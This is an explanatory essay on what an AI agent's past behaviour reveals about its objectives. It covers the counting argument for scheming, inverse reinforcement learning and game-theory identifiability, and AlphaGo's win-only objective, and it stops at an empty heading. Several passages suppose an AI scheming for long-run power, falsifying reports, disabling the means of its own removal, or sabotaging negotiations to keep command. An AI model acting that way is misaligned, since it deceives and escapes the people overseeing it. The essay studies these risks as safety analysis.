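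Belrose and Pope argue that the counting argument fails because it relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that an observer with no reason to favor any possibility should give them all the same probability. The results of this rule depend on how the observer divides up the possibilities. "Wants to keep its command" is one objective, but it becomes thirty if the leaders list "for one year", "for two years" and so on separately. The rule would then assign a higher probability to disloyalty, even though the longer list doesn't make the strategist any more likely to be disloyal.

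*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, uses Bertrand's paradox to explain why a "random" goal has no meaning until someone says how it is chosen. In the puzzle, we draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and then draw a straight line across the circle at random. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we pick its two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick a point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the line's midpoint from anywhere inside the circle. The answers differ because each method spreads the probability evenly over a different set of possibilities.

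Belrose and Pope also doubt that there are goals to count. They think an AI learns many habits that different contexts trigger, and people may then describe the resulting behavior as the pursuit of a goal. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's example of a frog that snaps at flies in a pond where the flies are also the little black dots. Fodor thought that natural selection couldn't settle whether the frog was after flies or little black dots. Belrose and Pope answer that there is nothing more to settle, since evolution and training only have to produce systems that behave the right way in all the situations they are likely to meet.

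This is the interpretive view of objectives again. The strategist is quite likely to encounter a peace offer from a losing enemy. Belrose and Pope consider it a major open question which of an AI's learned patterns will dominate in unfamiliar situations. Still, they estimate a probability of perhaps 0.1 percent or less that scheming will emerge on its own in future AI systems.

### Can the counting argument be repaired?

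Defenders of the argument say that the overfitting example counts functions when it should count the settings of a network. Training adjusts these settings, and many different settings can produce the same function.

Suppose a program has 100 bits. A rule for addition takes up 20 of them and the other 80 can be anything, so 2⁸⁰ programs add correctly. A table of memorized answers takes up 60 and leaves 40 free, so only 2⁴⁰ programs use a table. Programs with the rule outnumber programs with a table by about a trillion to one, so on a counting argument we should expect networks to generalize. Steven Byrnes, in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, argues on these grounds that counting and a preference for simplicity are equivalent.

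I'd be wrong to treat that as a full rescue, however, because it replaces the original argument with a different one.

A long list of harmful objectives that fit an agent's behavior does not by itself make a harmful one more likely. That likelihood depends on how many of the network settings that training could reach lead to each objective, and nobody understands large networks well enough to count them.

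Byrnes makes a stronger point about agents that can scheme. For a sufficiently capable agent, every long-term goal is compatible with good performance in training, because performing well is the best way to serve that goal. Evidence that simple networks generalize sensibly has little relevance to such agents. He agrees that counting arguments provide negligible evidence of disaster if scheming is ruled out for other reasons.

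The success of ordinary networks also doesn't show that training avoids harmful objectives. A strategist that wants victory and one that wants to keep its command would both do well in a thirty-first campaign, so both generalize in the sense that Belrose and Pope's examples measure. To show that training avoids harmful objectives, the examples would have to include situations where the intended objective and its rivals lead to different behavior.

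One well-known experiment did include such a situation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. According to another comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, placing the coin at random in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed this. Astronomically many bizarre rules would also have matched the altered levels, but the agent learned to go to the coin. The experiment partly supports each side, because training produced an unintended objective when the evidence was ambiguous, but a small amount of evidence distinguishing that objective from the intended one was enough to correct it.

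### Priors from knowledge of the training process

In the discussion below *Counting arguments in AI safety*, its author draws a comparison with biology. Only a tiny share of the possible sets of DNA that would produce an organism smarter than a mouse would give it legs. Evolution favors legs, so someone who only counted would wrongly expect clever animals to be legless. The author still grants that counting provides some evidence, but thinks it should be given less weight the further it is from how developers train AI systems.

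Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioral selection model (2025) starts from the selection process. It asks which patterns of thought inside an AI would lead it to take the actions that get those same patterns selected. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up post, describes three kinds that do well by this test:

- Fitness-seekers want to be selected, or want something close to it, such as a high reward.
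- Schemers want power over the long run for some other purpose, and being selected is a means to it.
- Kludges are bundles of narrower motives that happened to work in training, such as flattering the user.

Consider three kinds of AI strategist: one that seeks high scores, one that schemes, and one that is a bundle of habits. If only one way of behaving gets the best score, the best versions of all three behave identically in training but differently afterward. The score-seeker might falsify its reports once it can do so safely, the schemer might disable the government's means of removing it, and the bundle of habits might do nothing so ambitious.

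The leaders can learn more from the model than from a count, because it leads them to examine what the selectors rewarded. If the score is a poor measure of what developers want, an agent that pursues the intended objective may even be at a disadvantage, as an honest system might be when evaluators reward persuasive answers whether or not they are correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but no more likely to be right.

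But where several motives earn the same score, selection alone can't rank them, and the observer again needs a prior. The follow-up post also acknowledges that the model leaves out how an AI's motives might change when it reflects on them, which might be the main cause of the motives it ends up with. The model also ignores many of the specific ways a motive could arise.

Carlsmith discusses several such paths, some of which make a harmful objective more likely and others less likely. Early in training, before a model understands its situation, it can only score well by having goals close to what training rewards, which favors the intended objective or something near it. Training also penalizes a long-term goal whenever it makes the model give up reward now. But goals may have no time limit unless something imposes one, so a model could acquire long-term goals by accident.

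Scheming might also undermine itself. Once a model schemes, the content of its goal no longer affects its score, because schemers with other goals would behave the same way. The goal could then drift during training, and a model has less reason to scheme for a goal that won't survive.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that training might favor stand-ins for the intended objective because they are easier to pursue. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people mostly want food, company and freedom from pain. Pursuing these is much easier than calculating how every choice will affect their number of grandchildren. An agent that wants a reliable stand-in avoids the same kind of work. This is a reason to expect unintended objectives regardless of how many fit the agent's behavior.

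### Which objectives did training produce?

Researchers can test such claims by training many agents on ambiguous tasks and then removing the ambiguity. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents to find objects in small mazes. In each stage of training, the target was an object with one shape and one color, such as a red cross. An agent that reliably goes to red crosses may be pursuing crosses, red objects, or only red crosses.

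They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and ran 100 trials per pair. For each of 108 of these agents, they gave every object a score based on some of the pairs and tested the scores on the rest. In about 90 percent of cases, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. The agents' preferences between objects were mostly consistent, although nothing in training had required this.

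The preferences also followed a pattern. Shape usually mattered more than color, and agents were most attracted to crosses. Agents later trained on a second target kept some of their attraction to the first. If the two targets shared a feature, agents came to value that feature more, and they valued the new feature less than they otherwise would have.

Brown and Young explain this with a simple model. An object's value to an agent is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises the value of the target until the agent goes to it reliably. The increase goes mostly to the features that the network picks up most easily. In the simplest version, each feature's share is proportional to the square of its salience.

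Suppose shapes are twice as salient as colors, every feature starts with a value of 0, and training continues until the target is worth 5. After training on red crosses, "cross" is worth 4 and "red" is worth 1. In a maze with a blue cross and a red ring, the agent reaches the cross about 20 times as often as the ring, since e⁴⁻¹ ≈ 20. If its developers wanted it to collect red things, they would now discover that it usually goes to the cross instead.

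Suppose they train it again, on red rings. A red ring is worth 1 at the start, so training has to add 4, of which 3.2 goes to "ring" and 0.8 to "red". "Cross" is still worth 4. The agent now reliably chooses red rings, but it prefers a blue cross to a blue ring, even though its latest training included no crosses.

The full model uses 57 numbers for all 298 agents. After Brown and Young fitted it to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two stages better than the alternatives they tried. So an observer who knows how an agent was trained can do better than weighting every fitting objective equally.

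It is unclear how far this carries over to an AI strategist. Brown and Young used one kind of network, one training method and one task, and trained each agent only once. The agents' preference for shape probably comes from their kind of image-processing network. Their possible goals were also simple combinations of visible features, and none of the agents could have schemed.

### What each side has established

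As the counting argument's defenders say, good performance in training doesn't show that an AI has the intended objective, and the coin and maze experiments confirm that training sometimes produces another one. But Belrose and Pope are right that the number of fitting objectives can't give a probability unless we also know how likely training is to produce each one, and that training favors some far more than others. Neither side has shown which objectives training would favor in an agent capable of long-term strategy. Belrose and Pope's estimate of 0.1 percent needs evidence that training disfavors harmful objectives in such agents, just as a high estimate needs evidence that it doesn't.

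The leaders can't settle this with more victories. They would do better to find out what the AI's developers rewarded, in what order, and whether any stage of its training separated winning the war from staying in command.

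## Can we predict the agent without knowing its objective?

A practical leader could object that the government only needs to know what its strategist will do, not what the strategist wants. On this view, if two objectives lead to the same orders in every situation, the government doesn't need to know which one the strategist has.

The objection holds for objectives that always lead to the same behavior. An objective that differs from objective A only by potential shaping leads to the same orders as A in any war with the same discount factor, so confusing the two would do the leaders no harm. But "wants victory" and "wants to keep its command" lead to the same orders only in the situations in the record. Whether the leaders can ignore the difference depends on what they are trying to predict.

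Some predictions don't require knowing the agent's objective. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the "reduced-form" models that economists use to summarize people's behavior without inferring their preferences. These models can predict the effects of a change if similar changes have happened before. If the thirty campaigns included wet and dry seasons, the leaders can predict how the strategist will fight in the rain from how it fought in past wet seasons.

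Rawat and Rust give Denmark as a harder case. It has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate had hardly varied, so past purchases gave little direct evidence of what buyers would do under a lower tax. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) instead estimated what car owners wanted, then calculated how they would behave under other tax rates. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on gasoline could make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions. A peace offer, like the lower car tax, is unlike anything in the record.

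### When ambiguity is harmless

Skalse and colleagues give a precise test for whether an observer's data are good enough for a given use. They sort all possible reward functions into classes in two ways. In one sorting, two reward functions belong to the same class if they would produce the same data. In the other, they belong to the same class if they give the same answer to the question the observer cares about. The data are sufficient if every class in the first sorting fits entirely inside a class in the second. If f(R) is the data that a reward function R would produce and g(R) is the answer it gives, the condition is that, for any two reward functions R₁ and R₂:

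if f(R₁) = f(R₂), then g(R₁) = g(R₂)

Suppose the leaders know the complete policy of the noisy strategist from the two-decision war, which attacks 75 percent of the time and hands back command 73 percent of the time. They want to build a successor that has the same objective but never makes a mistake. Objectives A and B and infinitely many others fit the noisy policy, but they all have the same best policy in this war: attack, then hand back command. The leaders can therefore build the successor with any objective that fits, and it will give the right orders.

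They can also predict the effects of some changes. Suppose they offer the strategist a bonus worth 1 for handing back command. Under objective A, the rewards at Victory become 2 and 0, and under objective B they become −8 and −10. Both objectives predict that the strategist will now hand back command 88 percent of the time and attack 86 percent of the time. The leaders need to know λ and how much the strategist values the bonus, but they don't need to know which objective it has. (This wouldn't work with a perfectly rational strategist that keeps command, because its behavior doesn't show how large a bonus would change its mind.)

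In the largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of, Barnes and colleagues (2024) used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate travelers' preferences between routes. The resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 percent. For recommending routes, it doesn't matter which of two reward functions is the true one if both lead to the same recommendations.

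The test fails when the dynamics change. A bonus for reaching Victory and a penalty for ending in Stalemate, such as the earlier 10 and 990, can cancel on average at one success rate but not at another. Reward functions that fit the original behavior perfectly can therefore lead to very different predictions about the new war.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen with any numbers. Wherever an action's dynamics have changed, a reward function that fits the old behavior can give that action any average reward under the new dynamics. They note that the result requires letting the reward depend on what happens after the action. This is a reasonable assumption for a strategist, which presumably cares whether its attacks succeed. Even without it, if the strategist is rewarded for ordering the attack, objectives A and B can lead to different choices in a changed war, as they did when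 attacks could only end in Stalemate.

A different kind of data can leave us unable to predict the agent even if the world stays the same. Suppose the strategist truthfully tells the leaders that it prefers victory to stalemate and stalemate to defeat. If victory is worth 1 and defeat 0, stalemate could be worth 0.9 or 0.1, so the leaders can't tell whether the strategist would give up a certain stalemate for an even chance of victory or defeat.

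A better algorithm can't help either, because anything it calculates from an ambiguous policy is at least as ambiguous. Combining two kinds of data can help if each rules out reward functions that the other leaves possible, but Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds leave similar ambiguities when they come from the same environment.

They also warn that if situations in the new world are very different from those in the old one, predictions depend mostly on which reward functions the learning algorithm happens to favor. The practical objection therefore holds for a thirty-first campaign like the others, but not for a peace offer.

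Econometricians also study how to make predictions without identifying every part of a model. *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games* (2024) takes whatever an earlier analysis established about a model's parameters and works out what this implies about new circumstances. Researchers can then change the earlier analysis's assumptions without needing a new prediction method.

### Choosing when the fitting objectives disagree

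Skalse and colleagues' test gives only a yes or no. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) object that the test is hard to apply outside simple cases and that a "no" doesn't show how much the disagreement matters. The objectives might give only slightly different answers, or one answer might be disastrous.

Most existing methods pick one reward function from the feasible set and act as if it were the true one. Lazzati and Metelli instead consider every reward function in the set. For each option x, they find the reward function R under which that option would do the most damage. They then choose the option whose worst case is least bad:

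choose x to minimize the largest value of loss(R, x), over every R in the feasible set

The remaining worst-case loss measures how inadequate the data are for the decision. If this loss is too large, the observer needs more data or has to accept a weaker guarantee.

In one experiment, a simulated person called Alice drives along a road with balls, squares and triangles in its lanes. The observer doesn't know what value she gives each kind of object. The observer has six pieces of feedback about her preferences and wants to know how much more she would like a policy of always steering right than one of always steering left. The reward functions that fit the feedback give answers from −0.62 to 1.02.

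The robust answer is the midpoint, 0.2, which can't be wrong by more than 0.82. An arbitrary reward function that fit the feedback could be wrong by as much as 1.64. Alice's true preference was 0.39, so the robust answer was off by only 0.19. But the range includes both negative and positive numbers, so the observer still can't tell from the feedback which policy she preferred.

The leaders could use this method to decide who should negotiate if the enemy offers peace. Suppose that sending the strategist leads to no loss if it wants victory, but a loss of 100 if it wants to keep its command, because it would then wreck the talks. The ministers are worse negotiators, so sending them leads to a loss of 20 in either case. The robust choice is to send the ministers, since the worst possible loss is then 20 instead of 100. The leaders can make this choice without deciding what the strategist wants.

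The method's drawback is that it ignores how probable each objective is. If the leaders think the odds are 4 to 1 that the strategist wants victory, letting it negotiate has an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20, the same as sending the ministers. At 99 to 1, the expected loss is only 1, but leaders who follow the robust rule would still send the ministers. Lazzati and Metelli use the worst case because they assume the observer has no prior over the feasible set. If the leaders have learned something about how the strategist was trained, they may want to use that knowledge.

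The answer also depends on which objectives the leaders consider. Alice's reward function had only three unknown numbers, each between 0 and 1. The strategist's feasible set could include an objective that would lead it to sabotage the army if the ministers took over the talks. If the leaders consider every such objective, all their options may have equally bad worst cases, and the method can't help them choose.

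### Beliefs and aims can compensate for each other

Most results so far assume the agent knows the true dynamics. Without this assumption, more explanations fit the same behavior, as with the column that halted in front of a bridge.

Suppose a strategist doesn't know whether an enemy garrison is weak or strong. An attack will succeed if the garrison is weak and fail if it is strong. We can compare a confident strategist, which thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, with a doubtful one, which thinks there is only a 25 percent chance that the garrison is weak:

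| | Confident strategist | Doubtful strategist |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the garrison is weak | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Value of a successful attack | 10 | 20 |
| Value of a failed attack | −4 | −8/3 |
| Value of holding if the garrison is weak | 5 | 10 |
| Value of holding if the garrison is strong | 5 | 10/3 |
| Expected value of attacking | 3 | 3 |
| Expected value of holding | 5 | 5 |

The confident strategist calculates the value of attacking as 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3. The doubtful one gets the same answer from 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × (−8/3) = 3. Both choose to hold. The doubtful strategist considers a weak garrison half as likely but values every outcome in that case twice as much. It considers a strong garrison one and a half times as likely but values every outcome in that case two-thirds as much. These differences cancel, so the two strategists would also agree about any other order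 whose values followed the same pattern.

Decision theorists call values like these "state-dependent utilities" because the value of a result depends on the actual state of the world. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) lists conditions under which one set of probabilities and one set of values can explain a person's choices. The probabilities are unique only if we assume that each result is equally valuable in every state. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane point out in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990) that this uniqueness depends on what we count as the same result in different states, and that there may be several reasonable choices.

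For example, the leaders might offer the strategist bets to measure its beliefs, and find that it is indifferent between receiving a crate of shells if the garrison is weak and receiving one if the garrison is strong. If it values the shells equally in both cases, it must think the two are equally likely. But if it values them three times as much when the garrison is strong, it must think there is a 75 percent chance that the garrison is weak, since 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 × 3. The leaders therefore can't infer the strategist's beliefs from the bet unless they already know how much it values the shells in each case.

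This ambiguity is harmless until something changes the strategist's beliefs. Suppose the leaders prove to the strategist that the garrison is equally likely to be weak or strong. The confident strategist already believed this, so it still chooses to hold. The doubtful strategist now values attacking at 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × (−8/3) = 8.67 and holding at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (10/3) = 6.67, so it attacks. The two strategists gave the same orders before the proof, but now their orders differ because the proof corrected a belief that only the doubtful one held.

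The leaders could try to avoid the problem by assuming that the strategist's beliefs are accurate. This assumption is reasonable for events the strategist has seen many times, such as attacks on ordinary garrisons, but much less so for a peace offer, where nobody has any frequencies to learn from.

### How far a known objective can predict behavior

Bellot and colleagues derive their bounds for an agent whose objective is known but whose beliefs are not. They assume the agent takes whichever action has the highest expected utility according to its model of the world, and the observer can see how much utility each result gives the agent. They also assume the agent is "grounded", meaning its model correctly predicts the effects of every action in the environment where the observer watched the agent.

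Even a grounded agent's model can differ from what an observer expects, because different causal mechanisms can produce the same observed frequencies. Bellot and colleagues call an agent "weakly predictable" in a new environment if the observer can rule out at least one of its possible actions, and "strongly predictable" if the observer can rule out all but one. The observer can rule out an action only if, under every model that fits the observations, some alternative is better.

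Their example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, here called treatment 0 and treatment 1. The system wants as many patients as possible to be healthy, and it knows how well each treatment works on the patients it has seen:

| | Share of patients | Healthy after treatment 0 | Healthy after treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure in a certain range | 40% | 50% | 100% |
| Blood pressure outside that range | 60% | 33% | 33% |

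Treatment 1 is better for patients inside the range and equally good for everyone else. Suppose all the system's patients are taking a second drug that moves their blood pressure into the range. It seems obvious that the system will choose treatment 1.

But the system may believe that patients whose blood pressure was already in the range differ from those the drug moved there. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that fit the table exactly. In one, 80 percent of all patients on the second drug would be healthy after treatment 1 and 20 percent after treatment 0, so the system would choose treatment 1. In the other, the figures are 40 percent and 80 percent, so it would choose treatment 0. Nothing in the system's past behavior shows which model it uses.

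The observer can still calculate limits. The 40 percent of patients who were already in the range should respond as before. If they receive treatment 1, all of them will be healthy. The observer knows nothing about how the other 60 percent will respond, so the share of all patients who are healthy could be from 40 to 100 percent. With treatment 0, half of those already in the range will be healthy, which is 20 percent of all patients, so the overall share could be from 20 to 80 percent.

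In the least favorable case for treatment 1, 40 percent of patients are healthy after that treatment and 80 percent after treatment 0, a gap of −0.4. In the least favorable case for treatment 0, 20 percent are healthy after that treatment and 100 percent after treatment 1, a gap of −0.8. Each treatment is worse than the other under some model the system might have, so the observer can't rule out either one.

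Bellot and colleagues' theorem generalizes this calculation. The observer can rule out an action if and only if some alternative's lowest possible expected utility is higher than that action's highest. When no alternative passes this test, there are two models that fit all the observations but rank the actions differently.

The bounds do exclude actions when the new condition was already common in the record. Suppose 90 percent of the patients had been in the blood-pressure range, with the same results as before. At least 90 percent would be healthy after treatment 1, but at most 45 + 10 = 55 percent after treatment 0. The observer could exclude treatment 0, leaving only treatment 1, so the system would be strongly predictable. With these success rates, the observer can exclude treatment 0 whenever more than two-thirds of the earlier patients were in the range.

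Watching the agent in several environments can also narrow the bounds. If the agent's beliefs are only approximately accurate, the bounds widen. When Bellot and colleagues allowed the agent's probabilities to differ from the real ones by up to 0.1, on a standard measure of distance, the minimum gaps fell from −0.4 and −0.8 to about −0.55 and −0.88. If the agent knows that something has changed but the observer knows nothing about how the agent understands the change, the minimum gaps fall to −1, the lowest possible value, and the observer can't rule out anything.

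These results could help the leaders when the new conditions are ones they have often seen before. If it rained during most of the thirty campaigns, the leaders may be able to rule out some orders for a strategist with a known objective in a war where it always rained. They can't do this for a peace offer, because the rarer a condition is in the record, the closer the bounds come to allowing any order.

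The leaders also don't know the strategist's objective, whereas the medical example assumes that the system's objective is known. Bellot and colleagues consider a system that has learned to pursue a substitute for health, such as its own idea of how the disease is progressing. Without any assumption about how the substitute relates to health, the minimum gaps are again −1, so past behavior gives no information about what the system will choose. If the observer knows that at least 90 percent of healthy patients also count as successes by the system's own standard, whatever the treatment or blood pressure, the minimum gaps rise to −0.64 and −0.82, which gives some information but not enough to exclude either treatment.

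To use this approach, the leaders would have to know how often a victory also gave the strategist what it wanted. The army's records list thirty victories, but not how satisfied the strategist was with any of them.

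## What do wins in a contest reveal about the winner's aims?

A long run of wins is good evidence that a player prefers winning to losing and knows how to win. It is poor evidence of what else the player values, partly because of how decision theorists measure preferences.

### Two outcomes and five

A utility function gives every outcome a number, and a rational player chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Like the rewards that Amin and Singh rescaled, utilities have no natural zero or unit, so we can multiply them all by a positive number and add a constant without changing any choice. Suppose a player values a win at 10 and a loss at −5. Dividing both numbers by 15 and adding one-third turns them into 1 and 0. We can do the same for anyone who prefers winning, so in a game with only two outcomes, all such players have the same utility function. A plan that wins with probability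 p is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p to each of them, so they all try to choose the plan most likely to win, whatever their reasons for wanting to win.

Wars can end in more than two ways. Here are two strategists that agree about the best and worst of five outcomes:

| Outcome | Bold strategist | Thrifty strategist |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap victory | 1 | 1 |
| Costly victory | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Negotiated peace | 0.3 | 0.8 |
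| Stalemate | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Defeat | 0 | 0 |

Choosing the zero and the unit fixes two of the five numbers, and the other three can be anything. (This holds even for a strategist that wants to keep its command and so might rank stalemate above victory.) Suppose the choice is between a certain peace and an attack with a 70 percent chance of a costly victory and a 30 percent chance of defeat. The bold strategist attacks, because it values the attack at 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 and peace at 0.3. The thrifty one makes peace, because it values the attack at 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 and peace at 0.8.

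An observer who sees only whether an agent won or lost can't infer any of the three free numbers, or even tell whether a victory used few resources or many. The thrifty strategist might win less often because it prefers a 60 percent chance of winning with few resources to a 90 percent chance of winning with many. The observer can't distinguish it from a less able strategist, or from one that faced a tougher enemy.

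### Results and moves in Go

In the board game Go, an observer can learn much more from the moves than from the result, because a game has only two results but many possible scores. The players take turns placing stones, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The second player usually gets 7.5 bonus points, and the half point rules out ties. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, maximized its chance of winning and gave no extra weight to winning by fifty points rather than half a point.

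KataGo, a program from 2019, also values the score. Wu's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) gives its utility for finishing x points ahead:

±1 + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀) / b)

The first term is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second grows with the margin but levels off. In it, b is the width of the board, x₀ is the margin KataGo expects at the start of its search for a move, and c is the weight on the score, which was 0.4 for most of its training. On a full-size board (b = 19) with x₀ = 0, a half-point win is worth 1.01, a 20.5-point win 1.21 and a 40.5-point win 1.29. KataGo would therefore give up a certain half-point win for a chance at winning by 20.5 points if the risk of losing by half a point was below about 9 percent, while a player maximizing only its chance of winning would not accept any such risk.

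In a close game, a program that values only winning and one that also values its margin of victory both mostly look for the move most likely to win. Once a win is safe, their choices can differ, because the first program has no reason to prefer a move that gains ten points to one that loses five, as long as both moves still win. When AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, by half a point in 2017, Google's *Day 1* (2017) called it a close game. But according to Tom's Hardware's *'AlphaGo' AI Scores Narrow Win Against Ke Jie, World's Top 'Go' Player*, DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis explained that AlphaGo gave less priority to large margins. The half-point margin is therefore poor evidence that AlphaGo came close to losing.

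Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2020), in *SAI*, attribute AlphaGo's weak endgame moves to its win-or-lose reward. Their own program, SAI, plays on a 9×9 board and has a setting that controls how strongly it pursues a large margin. Playing White against a much weaker network, three versions of SAI averaged a 97.2 percent win rate and a 7.5-point margin. With a mild setting that applied only when SAI estimated it was ahead, the same versions averaged 97.7 percent and 17.7 points. The win rate alone would not have revealed this change. A stronger setting raised the margin to 36.2 points but lowered the win rate to 90.7 percent.

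Morandin and colleagues also compared SAI with Leela Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaGo's design. Leela Zero won all 200 of its games against the weak network, and a version of SAI that played for high scores won 194 of 200. Two strong amateurs then judged 20 wins by each program without knowing which had played. They estimated that Leela Zero won by 6.3 points on average and SAI by 16.0, and they found no suboptimal moves in 11 of Leela Zero's wins and 18 of SAI's. Yet Leela Zero was the stronger player, winning 359 of 400 games against SAI. Many of the moves the judges called suboptimal were errors only for a player trying to win by more points.

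Even the margin of victory doesn't show what SAI values. The setting makes SAI underestimate its lead. At the extreme, SAI treats every position as even and fights for every point, although it is still only trying to win. A player that wants points can therefore look like one that wants only to win and underrates its position. SAI's makers know that they changed its beliefs rather than its aims, but someone who sees only its games can't tell which was changed.

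### How commentators misread AlphaGo

Human professionals usually treat a loss of points as a mistake, and this assumption affected how they read AlphaGo's games against Lee. One professional called move 80 of the first game "slack". Kierulf, in *Four More Games*, wondered whether AlphaGo had already calculated that it was winning and was removing the remaining risk. The mathematics magazine Chalkdust quotes *Nature* as remarking that the program seemed to be "holding back its power" and explaining that it sometimes gave up material because it was maximizing its chance of winning.

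Commentators also had trouble telling who was ahead. Scientific American's *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion* reports that the live commentators on the first game were confused until just before Lee resigned, while DeepMind's staff could see AlphaGo's own evaluation and were fairly sure it was winning. In the second game, according to the American Go E-Journal, AlphaGo rated its chances highly from about the midpoint, but the professionals still couldn't say who led. An essay published by the Future of Life Institute suggested that Lee may have been steadily falling behind in games that looked even, because AlphaGo aimed for a certain win by half a point rather than a larger margin. AlphaGo's unfamiliar style could also explain some of the confusion.

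In the fifth game, AlphaGo passed up a strong continuation and let a group of its stones die. Fan Hui, a professional Go player who wrote the official commentary, asked whether this was another critical blunder like those AlphaGo had made in the fourth game. According to *Challenge Match*, Fan checked the program's data and found that its estimated chance of winning had barely changed. The dead stones also made a large gain possible elsewhere on the board, and within ten moves the estimate had climbed above 70 percent. Fan still thought the choice was foolish by the human standard of looking for the best move.

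The fourth game shows the same objective in a losing position. Kierulf's *Wishful Thinking* describes how AlphaGo, once it had no clear path to victory, lost points by making threats that Lee could easily refute. A player that values the score would want to keep a loss small, but one that counts all losses as equal has reason to give up points for even a tiny chance that the opponent will slip. This explains why AlphaGo was willing to lose points, but not why it chose threats with so little chance of working.

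An observer can therefore learn something from a program's moves that isn't visible in its results. A program that repeatedly gives up points in won positions probably doesn't value extra points much. But judging whether each move was a blunder or a matter of indifference requires an assumption about how well the program plays. Fan could check AlphaGo's own estimates, which the commentators couldn't see.

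### Working backward from an equilibrium

When two players respond to each other, an observer can't interpret one player's choices without considering the other's. Inverse game theory is the study of which payoffs could have led the players to act as they did.

For example, each week a strategist attacks either a hill fort or a river port, and the enemy can guard only one of them. An attack is worth 3 on an unguarded fort, 1 on an unguarded port and 0 on a guarded target. The game is zero-sum, meaning the enemy loses whatever the strategist gains. If the strategist always attacked the fort, the enemy would always guard it. In the Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its own plan alone, the enemy guards the fort 75 percent of the time and the strategist attacks it only 25 percent of the time. The fort is then unguarded 25 percent of the time and the port 75 percent, so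 attacking either is worth 0.75 on average (0.25 × 3 for the fort, 0.75 × 1 for the port), and the strategist has no reason to change.

The strategist attacks the more valuable target less often because the enemy defends it more. An observer who ignored the enemy would conclude that the strategist preferred the port, the less valuable target.

Now suppose the observer knows these percentages but not the payoffs. One payoff table that fits them has a zero in every cell. If every result is worth nothing, neither side can gain by changing its plan, so this table fits any equilibrium, as Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*. In the same way, constant rewards make any behavior optimal for a single agent.

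Many other payoff tables fit the same behavior. The strategist's payoffs are four numbers, one for each combination of attack and defense. Because the strategist uses both attacks, they must be equally good against the enemy's actual defense, which gives one equation and leaves three numbers free. If the observer assumes that the game is zero-sum, the enemy's behavior supplies a second equation. This determines the true table except for an added constant and a multiplier. The multiplier can be 1, 50, zero or even −1. At −1, the strategist wants to run into the guards and the enemy wants to keep the guards out of the strategist's way, but both behave exactly as before.

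This works only when there are two targets. With three, the payoff table has nine numbers, but the zero-sum assumption gives only four equations. The assumption also builds in much of the answer, since it implies that whatever is good for the strategist is equally bad for the enemy. A strategist that wants to keep its command isn't in a zero-sum contest, because a long war might suit both commanders.

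### What more observations can and can't do

Instead of trying to pick out the true payoff table, Barbara and colleagues estimate the feasible payoff set, which contains every table that fits the players' behavior, and ask how many observations this takes. They count how often each player takes each action and return all the tables for which those frequencies are an equilibrium. More observations locate the edges of the set more accurately, but they don't shrink it to a single table.

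If the players are in an exact equilibrium, even an approximate estimate of the set can require an unlimited number of observations. Suppose the enemy never changes its defense and the strategist always attacks the fort. The fort must be at least as good a target as the port, and it might be far better. But if the strategist attacks the port even once in a million weeks, the targets must be equally good, because a perfectly rational player never uses an inferior option. The two cases look the same for a very long time but lead to very different sets.

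Barbara and colleagues consider two ways around this. One is to assume that a player who uses an action at all uses it with some minimum frequency. If that minimum is 1 percent, about 300 observations give a 95 percent chance of seeing any particular action the player uses. The observer also has to estimate the frequencies, and the number of observations needed grows with 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error in the set. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as much data.

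The other way is to allow players to fall short of their best payoff by up to a small amount α. A rare attack on the port then no longer proves that the port is as good as the fort. The required number of observations is roughly proportional to

(n + log(1/δ)) / (ε² × α)

where n is the number of actions each player has and δ is the permitted chance of failure. The closer the players are assumed to be to perfect rationality, the more data the observer needs.

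Other information can shrink the set of games that fit the observations. In *Efficiently characterizing games consistent with perturbed equilibrium observations*, Ziani, Chandrasekaran and Ligett (2016) study an observer who watches slightly different versions of the same game, such as the same competition between firms in several cities. The observer also knows either how well each player did on average, which for two firms might be their quarterly revenue, or how some outside change, such as a tax, altered the payoffs. Ziani and colleagues compute the diameter of the set, the greatest distance between any two games in it. When the diameter is small, every game in the set is close to the true one.

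### When payoffs in a zero-sum game are recoverable

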